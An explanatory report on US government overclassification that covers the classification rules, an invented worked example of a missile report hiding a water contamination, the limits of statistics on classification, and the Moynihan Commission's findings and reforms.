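# Overclassification and the Delay Between Secret Harms and Public Knowledge

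## What is classified information, and what counts as overclassification?

Classified information is government information that officials have marked Confidential, Secret or Top Secret because its release could damage national security. Only people with official permission may read it, and anyone who passes it on without authority risks dismissal or prosecution. Overclassification means classifying information that does not meet the legal standard, or classifying information at too high a level or for too long. The Public Interest Declassification Board, which Congress created in 2000 to advise on what to release, describes overclassification as a longstanding problem in its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026). Some classified records describe harm that the government did to the public, so the classification rules determine who may learn of that harm and when.

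The American system rests mainly on orders that presidents issue on their own authority. Franklin Roosevelt issued the first in 1940, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure*, and his successors have rewritten the rules several times. Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) replaced the 1995 order and set the current rules. National Security Council staff began an overhaul in June 2022, but it led to no new policy, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). This office, part of the National Archives, oversees classification across the government. Its director issued new appeal procedures under Obama's order in August 2026, and the office's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) still names that order as the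 source of the rules.

Congress has legislated on only limited aspects of classification, including through the Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010, which the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* covers alongside the order. Nuclear information is the main exception to presidential control, as Lauren Harper points out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 keeps nuclear weapons information secret as Restricted Data. The act defines this information by subject, such as the design of a bomb or the production of its fuel, so it is secret from the moment someone produces it, without any decision by an official. A companion category, Formerly Restricted Data, is still classified despite its name. Obama's order leaves both categories to the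 act, and the order's usual expiry dates do not apply to them.

Agencies also withhold a lot of unclassified information, for instance to protect privacy or police investigations. Obama set rules for this material in a separate order, *Controlled Unclassified Information* (White House, 2010).

### The damage test

An official may classify information only if the government owns, produced or controls it and it falls into one of eight categories. The categories are military plans and weapons, information from foreign governments, intelligence activities and codes, foreign relations, science and technology that bear on national security, the safeguarding of nuclear materials, the weaknesses or capabilities of important systems, and weapons of mass destruction. A secret program in advanced AI would fit easily under technology or the capabilities of systems. An official can also classify a compilation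 of individually harmless facts if it reveals something new that meets the standard for classification.

The official must then judge how much damage unauthorized disclosure could do to national security, which determines the classification level. Information is Confidential if its disclosure "reasonably could be expected" to cause damage, Secret if the expected damage is serious, and Top Secret if it is exceptionally grave. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage but does not have to do so on the document, where a reference to one of the eight categories is enough.

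Under Obama's order, an official with significant doubt about the need for secrecy should not classify the information, and one with significant doubt about the level should choose the lower. Nobody outside the government can enforce either rule, because the order creates no rights that a person could take to court. The order also defines "damage to the national security" loosely, as harm to the national defense or foreign relations, taking into account such things as the information's sensitivity and value. This leaves most of the decision to the classifying official's judgment. Harper calls the phrase vague and wants Congress to order a strict definition. She notes that the CIA sometimes insists on keeping a document secret after the State Department has approved its release.

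### What secrecy protects

Much of this secrecy is easy to defend. A foreign official who passes documents to the CIA may go to prison or die if his name comes out. People who learn that an agency can read their messages will send them some other way. The design of a weapon helps others build it or defeat it, and a military plan in enemy hands can get the soldiers who carry it out killed. A diplomat whose fallback position has leaked has little left to bargain with. Allies share intelligence because they expect the United States to keep it quiet, and under the order, any unauthorized disclosure of what they hand over is presumed to do damage.

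People inside the system also worry about careless release. In 2026, President Trump said that one of his officials, Bill Pulte, could declassify "whatever" he wanted. A former official told DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants*, that the government could lose its means of breaking into computers, relations with other countries could suffer, and people could get killed.

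These arguments are strongest for a fairly narrow set of facts. Obama's order allows the longest secrecy for the identities of human sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction, because disclosing them can still be dangerous after the people who wrote the file have died. The arguments are much weaker for keeping secret the fact that an accident happened or that a program broke the law. But the same report can contain both a source's name and the news of an accident.

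### Who classifies, and who may read

Original classification is the first decision that a piece of information needs protection. Only the President, the Vice President, agency heads and others whom the President designates, and officials to whom they delegate the power in writing may make it. The Information Security Oversight Office counted 1,661 such delegations in fiscal year 2024, of which 694 allowed classification up to Top Secret, 963 up to Secret and four only up to Confidential. That may be more than the work requires. The office's inspectors found one agency where four officials held the authority and none had made an original classification decision in nearly 15 years.

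Derivative classification is far more common. Anyone who uses classified information in a new document must carry over its markings, and nearly everyone with a security clearance may do this. These writers do not reassess the damage that disclosure could cause. They take the markings from the source document or from a classification guide, in which an agency's original classifiers list which facts about a subject are secret, at what level and for how long.

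A single guide therefore affects thousands of individual decisions, and if it is badly written, people repeat its mistakes each time they use it. The inspectors examined nine guides that year, from the State and Commerce Departments and the military research agency DARPA, and found faults in all but one. Two did not give a classification level for every item. Three gave no specific reasons or left too much of the decision to the user. At one agency with a good guide, none of the employees the inspectors interviewed knew it existed.

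Before someone can read classified information, an agency must find them eligible (this finding is the clearance), and they must sign a nondisclosure agreement. They must also have a "need-to-know", which means that someone in the executive branch has determined that they require that particular information for a lawful government task. A Top Secret clearance therefore does not give someone access to every Top Secret file. For the most sensitive subjects, a few senior officials can set up a special access program, which has stricter entry rules and a short list of readers. In extreme cases, an agency head may admit only the director of the oversight office and none of its other staff.

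### The life of one report

Suppose that in March 2012 an engineer at an Air Force test range writes a two-page report on a new missile. The first page gives the missile's range and fuel recipe. The second page records that a tank leaked fuel that reached a nearby town's well.

The engineer has no authority to classify anything originally, and the program is too new to have a guide. She locks the report away and sends it to an office that has that authority, which has 30 days to decide. A general there concludes that an enemy who knew the range and the fuel could find ways to counter the missile, and that this would do serious damage. He classifies the first page Secret. He marks the document with his name and position, his office, the category that justifies the secrecy and the date it ends. He chooses the ordinary period of ten years, so the date is March 2022.

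The general also has to label each part of the report. The Code of Federal Regulations prescribes standard markings, and the training aid *Marking Classified Information* shows a sample page with the overall level in a banner and an (S) in front of each Secret paragraph. The paragraphs about the well should be marked (U), for unclassified, but the general is in a hurry and marks them (S) like the rest. His decision then goes into the program's first classification guide as a single line, "results of fuel tests: Secret, ten years".

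The classification then spreads to other documents without anyone making a new decision. In April an analyst uses the report for a quarterly review, together with a 2011 document that has a 25-year date. When sources differ, the writer must carry forward the longest period, so the whole review, including the information about the leak, is now Secret until 2036. A budget officer summarizes the review in a memo, and a colleague turns the memo into slides. A contractor studies the faulty tank, looks up the guide and stamps the study Secret. By December many documents mention the well and all of them are Secret, but only one man has considered whether the town's water was a matter of national security.

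Correcting all of those documents later is hard. If the general realizes his mistake in 2013 and corrects his own copy, somebody still has to find and change the review, the memo, the slides and the study. Every derivative document should list its sources, which would help, but writers often leave the list out. When the oversight office's inspectors checked 161 classified documents at five agencies in 2024, 34% had errors or discrepancies. The most frequent was a missing source list where the writer had cited "multiple sources". The sample is small, and four of the five agencies mainly used other agencies' secrets, so the percentage may not hold for the whole government.

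### When classification is wrong

Section 1.7 of Obama's order bars officials from classifying information, or keeping it classified, to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error. They also may not do so to avoid embarrassing a person or agency, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that needs no protection. They may classify basic scientific research only if it clearly relates to national security.

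The words "in order to" make the ban depend on motive. A record of a crime can lawfully stay secret if it would also reveal an intelligence source, so an official who wants to hide the crime can cite the source as the reason. An outsider who has not seen the document cannot tell which motive is real.

Overclassification, as used here, includes more than classification for these forbidden motives, and most of it requires no bad intent. Information may be classified even though it never met the standard. The paragraphs about the well are an example, though an Air Force lawyer might reply that traces in the water would reveal the fuel's formula. In that case, the chemistry could go into a classified addendum and the rest of the report could stay open, as the order tells officials to do whenever it is practicable and the secret part is small. Information may also be classified at too high a level.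 A Top Secret stamp on the missile's range would shut out engineers with Secret clearances who could have fixed the tank. Or the classification may last too long. If the Air Force scraps the missile in 2020 but the review stays Secret until 2036, the review is classified for sixteen years with nothing left to protect.

Officials can face sanctions for classifying information in violation of the order, as well as for leaking. The order also encourages people with access to challenge markings they think are improper, and promises that they won't face retribution. In November 2025, members of the Public Interest Declassification Board and the oversight office's director discussed how excess secrecy slows the sharing of intelligence among the people in government who need it.

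### Disclosure lag and early warning

Disclosure lag is the time between a harm and public knowledge of it. "Public knowledge" can mean several things, so the lag needs three end dates: the first accurate public report, official confirmation, and the release of the main records.

These dates can be years apart, partly because of the classification rules. A secret remains classified after a newspaper prints it, and officials still may not discuss it. An agency that receives a request for the records may refuse even to say whether they exist, if their existence is itself classified. In the invented case, a local paper might report the leak in 2019, the Air Force might admit it in 2024, and the records might come out in 2036. The lag is then seven, twelve or twenty-four years, depending on which date is used, so a defender of the system could accurately cite seven years and a critic twenty-four.

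People also learn something different at each date. In 2019 the townspeople have a story they cannot verify and the Air Force will not discuss. In 2024 they get confirmation that the story is true, but they may need the records to find out how much fuel reached the well and who knew.

Early warning is knowledge that reaches people who can act on it while the harm can still be prevented or reduced. Those people need not include the public. Informing a cleared Air Force inspector who could close the well in April 2012 would count as early warning, provided that someone had decided the inspector had a need-to-know. The 2019 newspaper story comes too late for anyone who has been drinking the water for seven years, though it might still protect children born later.

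Under Obama's order, an agency head or a deputy acting for the head "may authorize" the disclosure of classified information to people without clearances, such as the manager of a town's waterworks, in an emergency when there is an imminent threat to life. Agency procedures must keep both the number of recipients and the amount of information small, and the information remains classified after it is disclosed. Because the power is discretionary, an agency head who decides against disclosure does not violate the order.

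## How much is classified, what does it cost, and how much of it needs no protection?

Nobody knows how many classified documents exist, but until 2017 the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) at the National Archives published counts of the classification decisions that government agencies made each fiscal year. In fiscal 2017, the last year with figures, agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and about 49.4 million derivative ones, or about 845 derivative decisions for each original one, according to ISOO's *2017 Report to the President*.

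The balance between original and derivative classification decisions used to be very different. In 1987 agencies made more than two million original decisions and fewer than ten million derivative ones, according to ISOO's *FY 1987 Report to the President*.

| Fiscal year | Original decisions | Derivative decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 2,030,770 | 9.8 million |
| 1998 | 137,005 | 7.2 million |
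| 2004 | 351,150 | 15.3 million |
| 2008 | 203,541 | 23.2 million |
| 2009 | 183,224 | 54.7 million |
| 2012 | 73,477 | 95.2 million |
| 2016 | 39,240 | 55.2 million |
| 2017 | 58,501 | 49.4 million |

Derivative classification decisions peaked at 95.2 million in 2012, then fell by almost half in five years. Both the rise and the fall are hard to interpret. The total more than doubled between 2008 and 2009, and Top Secret decisions rose from 3.5 million to 19.1 million. The government is unlikely to have written five times as many Top Secret documents as the year before, so agencies probably changed how they counted. ISOO was unsure whether the 2017 figure was an anomaly or part of a trend. It also described the 2017 decrease as the first in four years, although the table at the back of its report shows decreases in 2013, 2014 and 2015.

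Original decisions are easier to count because few people can make them. The number of officials with that authority fell from 6,721 in 1987 to 4,109 in 2008, 1,867 in 2017 and 1,661 in fiscal 2024. The low number of original decisions may reflect some restraint, as ISOO inferred, but classification guides also reduce the number, because one line in a guide can cover any number of later derivative decisions. The agencies had 2,154 active guides in 2017.

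### What a "decision" measures

Agencies reported their totals on a government-wide form, the National Archives' *Standard Form 311* (2016), which sorted original classification decisions by level and by how long the secrecy would last. The numbers passed up through each agency. In the Army, commands reported to headquarters by October 15, and headquarters sent ISOO one combined report a month later, according to the U.S. Army's *Agency Security Classified Management Program Data, Standard Form (SF) 311 Reporting Requirements*.

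Agencies estimated their derivative classification totals because nobody could count every classified email by hand. ISOO's *Report to the President 2004* included an appendix on how to sample. In ISOO's *2016 Annual Report*, the office's director called the derivative data "problematic" for agencies to capture and for his staff to analyze.

Email makes classification decisions even harder to count. Suppose the analyst who wrote the quarterly review of the missile program emails a Secret summary to a thousand colleagues, and fifty of them reply with her text quoted underneath. An agency could count one decision, for the summary, or fifty-one, if it treats each reply as a new classified document, but the replies add no secret facts. One agency told the Information Security Oversight Office that it had created hundreds of classified documents. When inspectors looked in fiscal 2024, they found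 that most were replies to emails or forwarded copies.

The count also gives a one-line message the same weight as a 500-page study. It covers only a year's new markings, so it can't show how many older records are still classified. ISOO did not even have an accurate estimate of the records that agencies had exempted from release at 25 years and would have to review again at 50.

### Why the counting stopped

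In September 2018 ISOO stopped collecting agencies' counts of classification decisions and estimates of costs, at least temporarily. In *Reporting Waiver Granted for Fiscal Year (FY) 2018 Statistics* (2018), ISOO director Mark Bradley told agencies not to submit the two forms used to report them. He described this as the first step in a multiyear effort to find better measures. In the ISOO report for fiscal 2018, he explained that his staff had analyzed the agencies' data and that he had concluded the office needed uniform, accurate methods.

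He had good reasons. In 2017 some agencies reported declassification reviews in pages and others in documents, so ISOO could not add them up, and it suspected the same flaw in earlier years. It also could not audit or reconstruct the cost figures. People outside government had complained for longer. Aftergood (2006) called the office's methods "rudimentary" in *ISOO Reports Nine Percent Drop in Classification*, and when the 2017 report came out, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) called the statistics "often questionable".

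But the public also lost a lot of useful information when the bad data was dropped. Unredacted's *ISOO's FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019) notes that the annual report shrank from 69 pages to 12. The new report omitted the cost figure, the number of original decisions, and how often the government's appeals panel had overruled agencies. Flawed counts can still show a trend if agencies make the same mistakes every year, and ISOO had found that many agencies used fairly consistent methods from year to year.

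ISOO consulted agencies and civil society groups and designed a single questionnaire to replace the old forms for fiscal 2020, but an ISOO memo from that year shows that it postponed the questionnaire for another year and waived the old forms again. In September 2026, Harper wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute that there were still no government-wide figures on classification decisions after 2017. ISOO's latest report appears to be the one for fiscal 2024, released in September 2025 (ISOO, 2025). It counts the officials who can classify information, but not how much they or anyone else classified.

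### What secrecy costs

Agencies estimated that they spent $18.39 billion on classification in fiscal 2017. Private companies with classified contracts spent another $1.49 billion. ISOO broke the government's total down as follows:

| Category | Fiscal 2017 cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting and maintaining classified computer systems | $6.59 billion | 36% |
| Security management, oversight and planning | $5.45 billion | 30% |
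| Physical security | $2.63 billion | 14% |
| Personnel security | $2.14 billion | 12% |
| Education and training | $836 million | 5% |
| Classification management | $388 million | 2% |
| Operations security and countermeasures against spying devices | $238 million | 1% |
| Declassification | $103 million | 0.6% |
| Other items | $27 million | 0.1% |

For every dollar agencies spent declassifying records, they spent about $178 on the rest of the system. ISOO warned that keeping declassification spending low saves little in the long run, because an agency has to keep guarding whatever it doesn't release.

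The total cost of classification was $8.64 billion in 2008, but that figure can't be compared with totals from 2013 onward, which include the intelligence agencies' costs. Between 2013 and 2017, the total rose 58%, from $11.63 billion to $18.39 billion. Some of this increase may be due to accounting, since agencies told ISOO that they had trouble separating the cost of secrecy from the cost of other security. For example, if a guard protects a building that holds both classified files and expensive equipment, someone has to decide how much of his salary to count.

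The $18.39 billion estimate does not measure the cost of overclassification. A secure network is expensive however many unnecessary secrets it carries, so halving the number of secrets would not halve the bill. But the estimate leaves out losses that don't appear in a security budget, such as the time people lose when they can't read a report they need.

Later cost data are even harder to use. Agencies reported spending $1.5 billion on background checks for security clearances in fiscal 2021, about $714 million in 2022, about $300 million in 2023 and just over $983 million in 2024. The Information Security Oversight Office could not tell whether the drops up to 2023 were real or agencies had changed their bookkeeping. Bookkeeping seems the likelier cause, because changes in hiring would be unlikely to cut spending by four-fifths in two years and then triple it the next.

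### What officials guess

The most quoted figures for overclassification are guesses by people who had read a lot of classified material. Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, told Congress in 2004 that about half of classification was excessive. Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission, said that about three-quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been classified.

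Both were well placed to have an opinion, but neither drew a sample or kept a tally. Haave was speaking about classification in general, while Kean was speaking about what his commission read, which was mostly about terrorism and the government's response to it. He also read it after the attacks, when much of it had already become public or stopped mattering, so some documents that were sensitive when written may have looked harmless to him.

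People also disagree about which secrets are needless. Kean's commission concluded that the government should publish the total annual intelligence budget. The Senate agreed, but the White House and House Republicans blocked the proposal. Aftergood treats the secrecy of the total as a clear case of overclassification, but an official who thought that publishing it would help foreign spies would have considered the secrecy legitimate. Aftergood also points out that ISOO's statistics could not show what fraction of classification decisions were like this one.

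### What inspectors find

In fiscal 2017, ISOO staff examined 1,006 classified documents at ten agencies and judged that 40 of them, or 4%, did not appear to meet the damage test. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about one percentage point either way, but this sample was not random, because ISOO knew or suspected that most of the ten agencies were bad at marking documents. The 4% figure is therefore probably too high for the government as a whole.

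Other features of the audit make the 4% figure too low, and they matter more. The figure includes only documents that seemed to need no classification at all. It leaves out documents that were marked Top Secret but should have been Secret, and documents with a single secret sentence in twenty pages of harmless text. Another 208 documents lacked some of the markings that show which paragraphs are secret, and 79 of these had almost none. A reader of such a document has to treat all of it as classified, including any parts that are not. An inspector who doesn't work on missiles has little basis for telling a missile engineer that a detail is harmless, so inspectors probably caught only the obvious cases.

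The number of errors found also depends on who checks the documents. ISOO found 112 errors of all kinds per 100 documents, while agencies that reviewed their own documents found 67. Some of that gap exists because ISOO chose weak agencies to review, but the office thought the gap serious enough to need further study. About a quarter of the agencies that classify information reported no document review.

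Later inspections don't help much in estimating how much is overclassified across the government. In fiscal 2024 ISOO's staff again checked whether documents were classified too high or too low, but the office published only the overall error rate, not a separate figure for overclassification. The Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010 also required inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, to evaluate classification, but only at their own agencies, so their findings can't be added up into a government-wide rate.

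People with clearances formally challenged markings 721 times in 2017. Reviewers upheld the classification in 638 cases, overturned all or part of it in 58 (8%), and closed the rest for administrative reasons. The first review takes place inside the agency that is keeping the secret, which may help explain why so few challenges succeed even though the challengers know the subject. Few people want to challenge their employer in the first place. The Defense Department accounted for 677 of the challenges, while six large intelligence agencies, including the CIA and the NSA, reported a total of three.

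### What happens on appeal

When an agency refuses an outsider's request for a document, the requester can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP), which decides final appeals. In fiscal 2017 the panel ruled on 338 documents. It released 197 in full and 119 in part, and upheld the agency completely on 22, or 7%. From 1996 to 2017 it decided appeals on 2,935 documents and released at least part of 75% of them.

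The panel's members come from the departments and offices that run national security, including State, Defense and the intelligence director's office, rather than from groups that campaign for transparency. If they think a document can be released, it probably can. Their decisions are the best evidence that agencies keep a lot of old material secret without good reason.

We can't conclude that three-quarters of all secrets are needless, because people appeal for documents they think the government could release, not for warhead blueprints. When the panel's staff choose which appeals go first, they also consider the age of the documents and whether related material has already come out. Most of the documents are old. The cases from fiscal 2024 included papers about American involvement in Laos in 1961 and military intelligence from the 1991 Gulf War. A paper about Laos may have been properly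 secret in 1961 and harmless by 1991, in which case the agency was right to classify it but kept it secret too long.

"Released in part" is also a loose category, covering anything from a whole document minus one name to one paragraph out of forty pages. Over the whole period to 2017, the panel released 921 documents in full, or 31%, and 1,285 in part. In fiscal 2024 it released 20 of 33 documents in full, but those 20 were short and made up only 140 of the 436 pages.

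The method of review also affects how much is released. The panel removes only the parts of a document that are still secret. When agencies review their 25-year-old records, they often pass or fail each document as a whole, so one sensitive sentence keeps all of it closed. In these reviews, they released 41% of pages in 2016 and 55% in 2017. ISOO thought closer review explained much of the difference between these rates and the higher ones for individual requests.

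### What software can detect

The historian Matthew Connelly and colleagues used nearly a million State Department cables from the 1970s to train algorithms to predict from a cable's features whether an official had classified it. The algorithms identified about 90% of the classified cables and wrongly flagged fewer than 11% of the unclassified ones. Among the errors, the researchers found many cables that seemed overclassified and many that seemed underclassified.

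This shows that diplomats followed recognizable patterns, such as classifying cables about negotiations and military operations, but it does not measure how much they overclassified. An algorithm trained on officials' markings also learns their habits. If every embassy needlessly classified its reports on trade talks, the algorithm would treat those markings as correct. Reviewers had also withheld the text of the most sensitive cables, and diplomats' cables from the 1970s may not resemble today's drone footage or intercepted messages.

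### What range the evidence supports

A sound estimate would need a random sample of new classified documents from across the government, and several qualified people to judge each one without seeing the others' answers. Apparently no one has done this, so the evidence supports a rough minimum but no firm maximum.

At least a few percent of classified documents need no classification at all. If ISOO's 4% held everywhere, about two million derivative decisions were needless in 2017 alone. The share must be higher, and probably much higher, if overclassification also includes documents classified at too high a level or for too long, and those with harmless paragraphs marked secret. Haave's estimate of half is plausible on that broader definition, but nobody has measured it. The figure of three-quarters has the weakest support as an estimate for all classified information. Kean's remark and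 the appeals panel's record both contain that figure, but they describe different and narrow sets of documents. Kean was recalling what one commission had read, and the panel was ruling on mostly old documents that people had picked out because they expected to win.

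## What did the Moynihan Commission find, and what became of its reforms?

In 1994 Congress created the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, usually called the Moynihan Commission after its chairman, Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democratic senator from New York. Congress had set up only one such inquiry before, which proposed in 1957 to punish journalists who disclosed classified information, but that proposal never became law. Congress asked the new commission to find ways to classify less, so that the government could better protect its remaining secrets, and to examine how people get security clearances.

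President Clinton and the leaders of both parties in Congress chose the Moynihan Commission's twelve members, several of whom had run parts of the secrecy system. The members included John Deutch, then director of the CIA; Martin Faga, who had headed the agency that operates spy satellites; and Jesse Helms, a conservative Republican senator. Larry Combest, a Texas Republican who later chaired the House intelligence committee, was vice chairman. The full commission met 13 times, according to *Managing Secrecy* (Relyea, 1998), a study for Congress. Its staff interviewed officials and looked through about 100 classified documents at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. In March 1997 all twelve members endorsed the commission's *Report of the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy* (1997), which made 16 recommendations.

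The commission studied rules and procedures and deliberately left out particular secret operations. Its report is therefore good evidence of why officials classify too much, but weaker evidence of what the excess secrecy hid.

### Secrecy as regulation

In the report's *Chairman's Foreword*, Moynihan described secrecy as a form of government regulation. Most regulation concerns how citizens behave, while classification controls what they may know. The government has published ordinary regulations in the Federal Register since 1935, and citizens have had a legal procedure for challenging them since 1946. The executive orders that govern classification are also public, but many of the guides for applying them are classified, and people cannot object to the classification of a document they don't know exists.

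The Moynihan Commission found that representatives of the agencies that keep the secrets had drafted most of the executive orders on classification in private. Since the 1950s, presidents had issued a new order almost every time the White House changed parties, so officials who disliked one could wait for the next. Carter's 1978 rules on declassification had not taken full effect when Reagan cut them back in 1982. Reagan's order let officials use a marking that set no date for release, and by 1992 they were putting it on 95% of the documents they classified, according to the commission's *Common Sense Declassification and Public Access*. Clinton abolished the marking in 1995, but when the commission's staff visited the NSA more than a year later, nearly every intelligence report they looked at still carried it.

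### Why officials classify too much

In 1995 fewer than 5,400 officials could make original classification decisions, but about three million government and contract employees could classify derivatively. Most of these employees had little or no formal training in derivative classification, and most agencies did not evaluate how well they classified. When the Moynihan Commission's staff asked why certain briefing slides were classified, one answer was "I'm not sure." The commission's *Rethinking Classification* also describes a memo about a "family day" at an intelligence agency that was classified because the official who signed it worked under cover. The memo would have been unclassified without the official's name.

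Caution also pushes people toward secrecy. Elizabeth Goitein, a legal scholar at the Brennan Center for Justice, told a Senate hearing on overclassification that officials who fail to protect sensitive information face harsh penalties, while nobody has ever faced serious consequences for classifying wrongly (Goitein, 2023). Outsiders can't fully check that claim, because agencies don't publish most of their disciplinary records. But a former intelligence officer says in The Bulwark's *The Practical Perils of Overclassification* that he disciplined subordinates who mishandled secrets, even by accident, and never disciplined anyone for overclassifying.

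An article in Lawfare makes the same point in economic terms, arguing that classification is a free good for the classifier and that people overuse free goods. If the invented general had left the paragraphs about the town's well unclassified and they had revealed the fuel's formula, he could have lost his job. He avoided that risk by marking them Secret, but the Air Force had to pay to guard the documents and the townspeople went on drinking the water.

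Nobody outside the agencies did much to correct this. ISOO did not inspect any agency's classified documents on site between 1994 and late 1996, and it had formally reported an agency for abusing classification only once in its history.

The commission did not settle how much was overclassified. ISOO's director told its staff that the problem affected 5% to 10% of documents "at most", while Rodney McDaniel, a former National Security Council official, had estimated that only 10% of classification protected legitimate secrets. The commission's report set the two estimates side by side and warned that precise measurement might be futile, although Blanton (2016), in *National Security Archive Director Tom Blanton Testifies Today*, told Congress that the commission had given McDaniel's estimate far more credence.

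Moynihan sometimes overstated the numbers. In *Testimony of Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan* (1997), he told the Senate that officials had created roughly 400,000 new secrets at the Top Secret level in 1995. But about 374,000 of those were derivative decisions, which mostly repeat existing secrets.

### Hoarding and the Venona decryptions

Agencies also keep secrets from one another. Moynihan compared the government to a market in which agencies trade secrets for other secrets or for access, and withhold them when they get nothing in return. His main example was Venona, the US Army's project to decode messages that Soviet agents in the United States had sent to Moscow.

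The Venona project began in 1943, and its codebreakers read their first message in December 1946. From 1948 the Army shared the results with the FBI, whose director, J. Edgar Hoover, kept most of them in his vault. The CIA did not learn of the project until 1952, apparently because the messages showed that communists had infiltrated its wartime predecessor and neither the Army nor the FBI trusted the CIA.

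Moynihan also wrote that nobody told President Truman, relying on an official history by Robert Louis Benson and Michael Warner. They noted that Truman kept dismissing charges of espionage against people who appear in the messages under cover names. One was Alger Hiss, a former State Department official. Benson and Warner were more cautious than Moynihan. They found no definitive evidence that Truman had been told, and concluded that he either never got a briefing or did not grasp what it meant.

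Moynihan also reproduced a letter that Hoover sent to a friend of Truman's in May 1946, warning of a Soviet spy ring in Washington. The letter named Hiss, but it listed Dean Acheson, the undersecretary of state, first. Moynihan argued that absurd accusations like the one against Acheson discredited the accurate ones. The letter is good evidence that Truman's circle had reason to distrust Hoover. But Hoover wrote it seven months before anyone had read a Venona message, so it doesn't show that he withheld the decryptions.

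An American cipher clerk told Moscow about the project in 1948, and from 1949 the Soviet spy Kim Philby received summaries of the translations as a British liaison officer in Washington. The NSA did not begin releasing the messages to the American public until July 1995. For decades before that, Americans argued about who had been a spy without seeing some of the best evidence. Moynihan thought that more openness in the late 1940s could have calmed the fears that followed. Benson and Warner also saw the political damage, but thought continued secrecy was "not illogical" during the Korean War, when military leaders wanted to keep any advantage in codebreaking.

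Moynihan expanded this history into a book, which drew criticism even from people who wanted less secrecy. Steven Aftergood, then the leading outside expert on classification, wrote in *The Perils of Keeping Secrets* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1999) that Truman did receive some information from Venona. Another review, *D.C. Confidential* (2016), argues that Moynihan never shows that secrecy caused the Cold War disasters he blames on it. His larger claims about what openness would have prevented are speculative. But the Army and the FBI did keep evidence of Soviet spying from the CIA for about four years, and Moscow knew about Venona for most of that time.

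### What the commission proposed

The commission's main recommendation was a short law to govern classification. Officials could have classified information only when there was a "demonstrable need" to protect it for national security, and they would have had to weigh that need against the benefit of disclosure. Classification would have ended after ten years unless the agency recertified it using a current assessment of the risks. After 30 years, all information would have been declassified unless its release would demonstrably harm a person or an ongoing government activity. A National Declassification Center would have coordinated releases across agencies.

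Under the commission's proposal, the President would still have decided which kinds of information could be secret, but he would have had to publish the procedures and let the public comment on them. The commission also wanted a single oversight body, independent of the agencies that classify, and it wanted the CIA director to limit what counted as "intelligence sources and methods." Agencies had sometimes stretched that phrase to cover information from newspapers and public broadcasts.

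The balancing test could have mattered most for hidden harms, because it would have applied when an official first classified a document. The general would have had to consider the town's interest in its water as well as the damage to the missile program. But he would still have made the decision himself, and he might have judged the missile more important. The ten-year limit would have come too late to protect the people drinking from the well.

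Combest supported the report but thought it leaned too far toward openness. In his *Vice Chairman's Foreword*, he wrote that if the system had to favor either openness or secrecy, it should favor secrecy. He worried that a foreign intelligence service could piece together American methods from a mass of old documents, each harmless by itself. He also thought bulk declassification would divert trained people from more important intelligence work, and he preferred to release records on subjects of real public interest. He warned that Congress might weaken any bill until it did little except make people think the problem was solved.

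### The Government Secrecy Act

In May 1997 the four members of Congress on the commission introduced its proposals as the Government Secrecy Act, Moynihan and Helms in the Senate and Combest and Lee Hamilton in the House. The Senate leaders of both parties became cosponsors in March 1998. The Governmental Affairs Committee approved a revised version that June, but the full Senate never voted on it, and the House didn't pass its version either.

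The National Interest's *The Cult of Secrecy* reports that current and former intelligence officials complained vehemently about Moynihan's proposals. Some objections to a law were serious. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court said the President's power to classify information comes primarily from his constitutional role as commander in chief. On a strong reading of that decision, Congress can't tell him which military secrets to give up.

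The bill's supporters answered that Congress and the President share this power. Congress had already passed laws on nuclear secrets, intelligence sources and the records of President Kennedy's assassination, and in 1973 the Supreme Court had suggested that Congress could legislate on classification. These precedents make it hard to argue that every classification law is unconstitutional, but they don't settle what would happen if a law required the release of information the President considered dangerous.

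The committee's version largely avoided that fight. It kept the balancing test, moved ISOO from the National Archives to the President's office, and gave it more authority. Agencies could appeal ISOO's decisions to a review board and then to the President, but nobody could challenge a classification decision in court. This protected the President's power but left the executive branch to oversee itself, much as the executive orders had.

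The bill also drew practical objections. Relyea pointed out that the original version still allowed secrecy to protect "national security", which it defined broadly as national defense or foreign relations. He also thought the new declassification center might duplicate ISOO's work. A law would be slower to adapt to changing circumstances than an executive order, which a president can revise without a vote in Congress. Aftergood doubted that a law would be enough, because the Atomic Energy Act had long required continuous review of nuclear secrets, yet hundreds of millions of pages had still piled up.

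### The parts that survived

Moynihan next backed a more modest bill to create the Public Interest Declassification Board, which Congress passed in 2000. The board was meant to bring order to repeated requests from officials and members of Congress for records on particular subjects. Moynihan (2000), in *Statement of Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan*, told the Senate that the CIA had faced 87 such searches since 1993, including 12 on Guatemala. One of these took more than 900 hours and turned up 73 documents. A board of experts could advise the President on which searches were worth doing and how to avoid repeating them.

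The Public Interest Declassification Board makes recommendations to the President but can't order a release. The President chooses five of its nine members, and congressional leaders choose the other four. In its 2025 report, the board was still asking for the release of a 7,000-word summary of what intelligence agencies told presidents about al-Qaeda before the September 11 attacks. The 9/11 Commission had wanted its records made public.

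The National Declassification Center took even longer to create. The board called for one in a report, described by the History News Network, while Faga, the former Moynihan commissioner, was its acting chair. Obama's 2009 order created the center at the National Archives and gave it until the end of 2013 to process a backlog of old records, according to David (2013), a study of declassification published in *The American Archivist*. The center coordinates reviews, but agencies still control their own secrets. Blanton traces this weakness to the commission, which had promised that the center would not override agencies, apparently to satisfy Deutch. So even a center built to the commission's design would have had little power to force a release.

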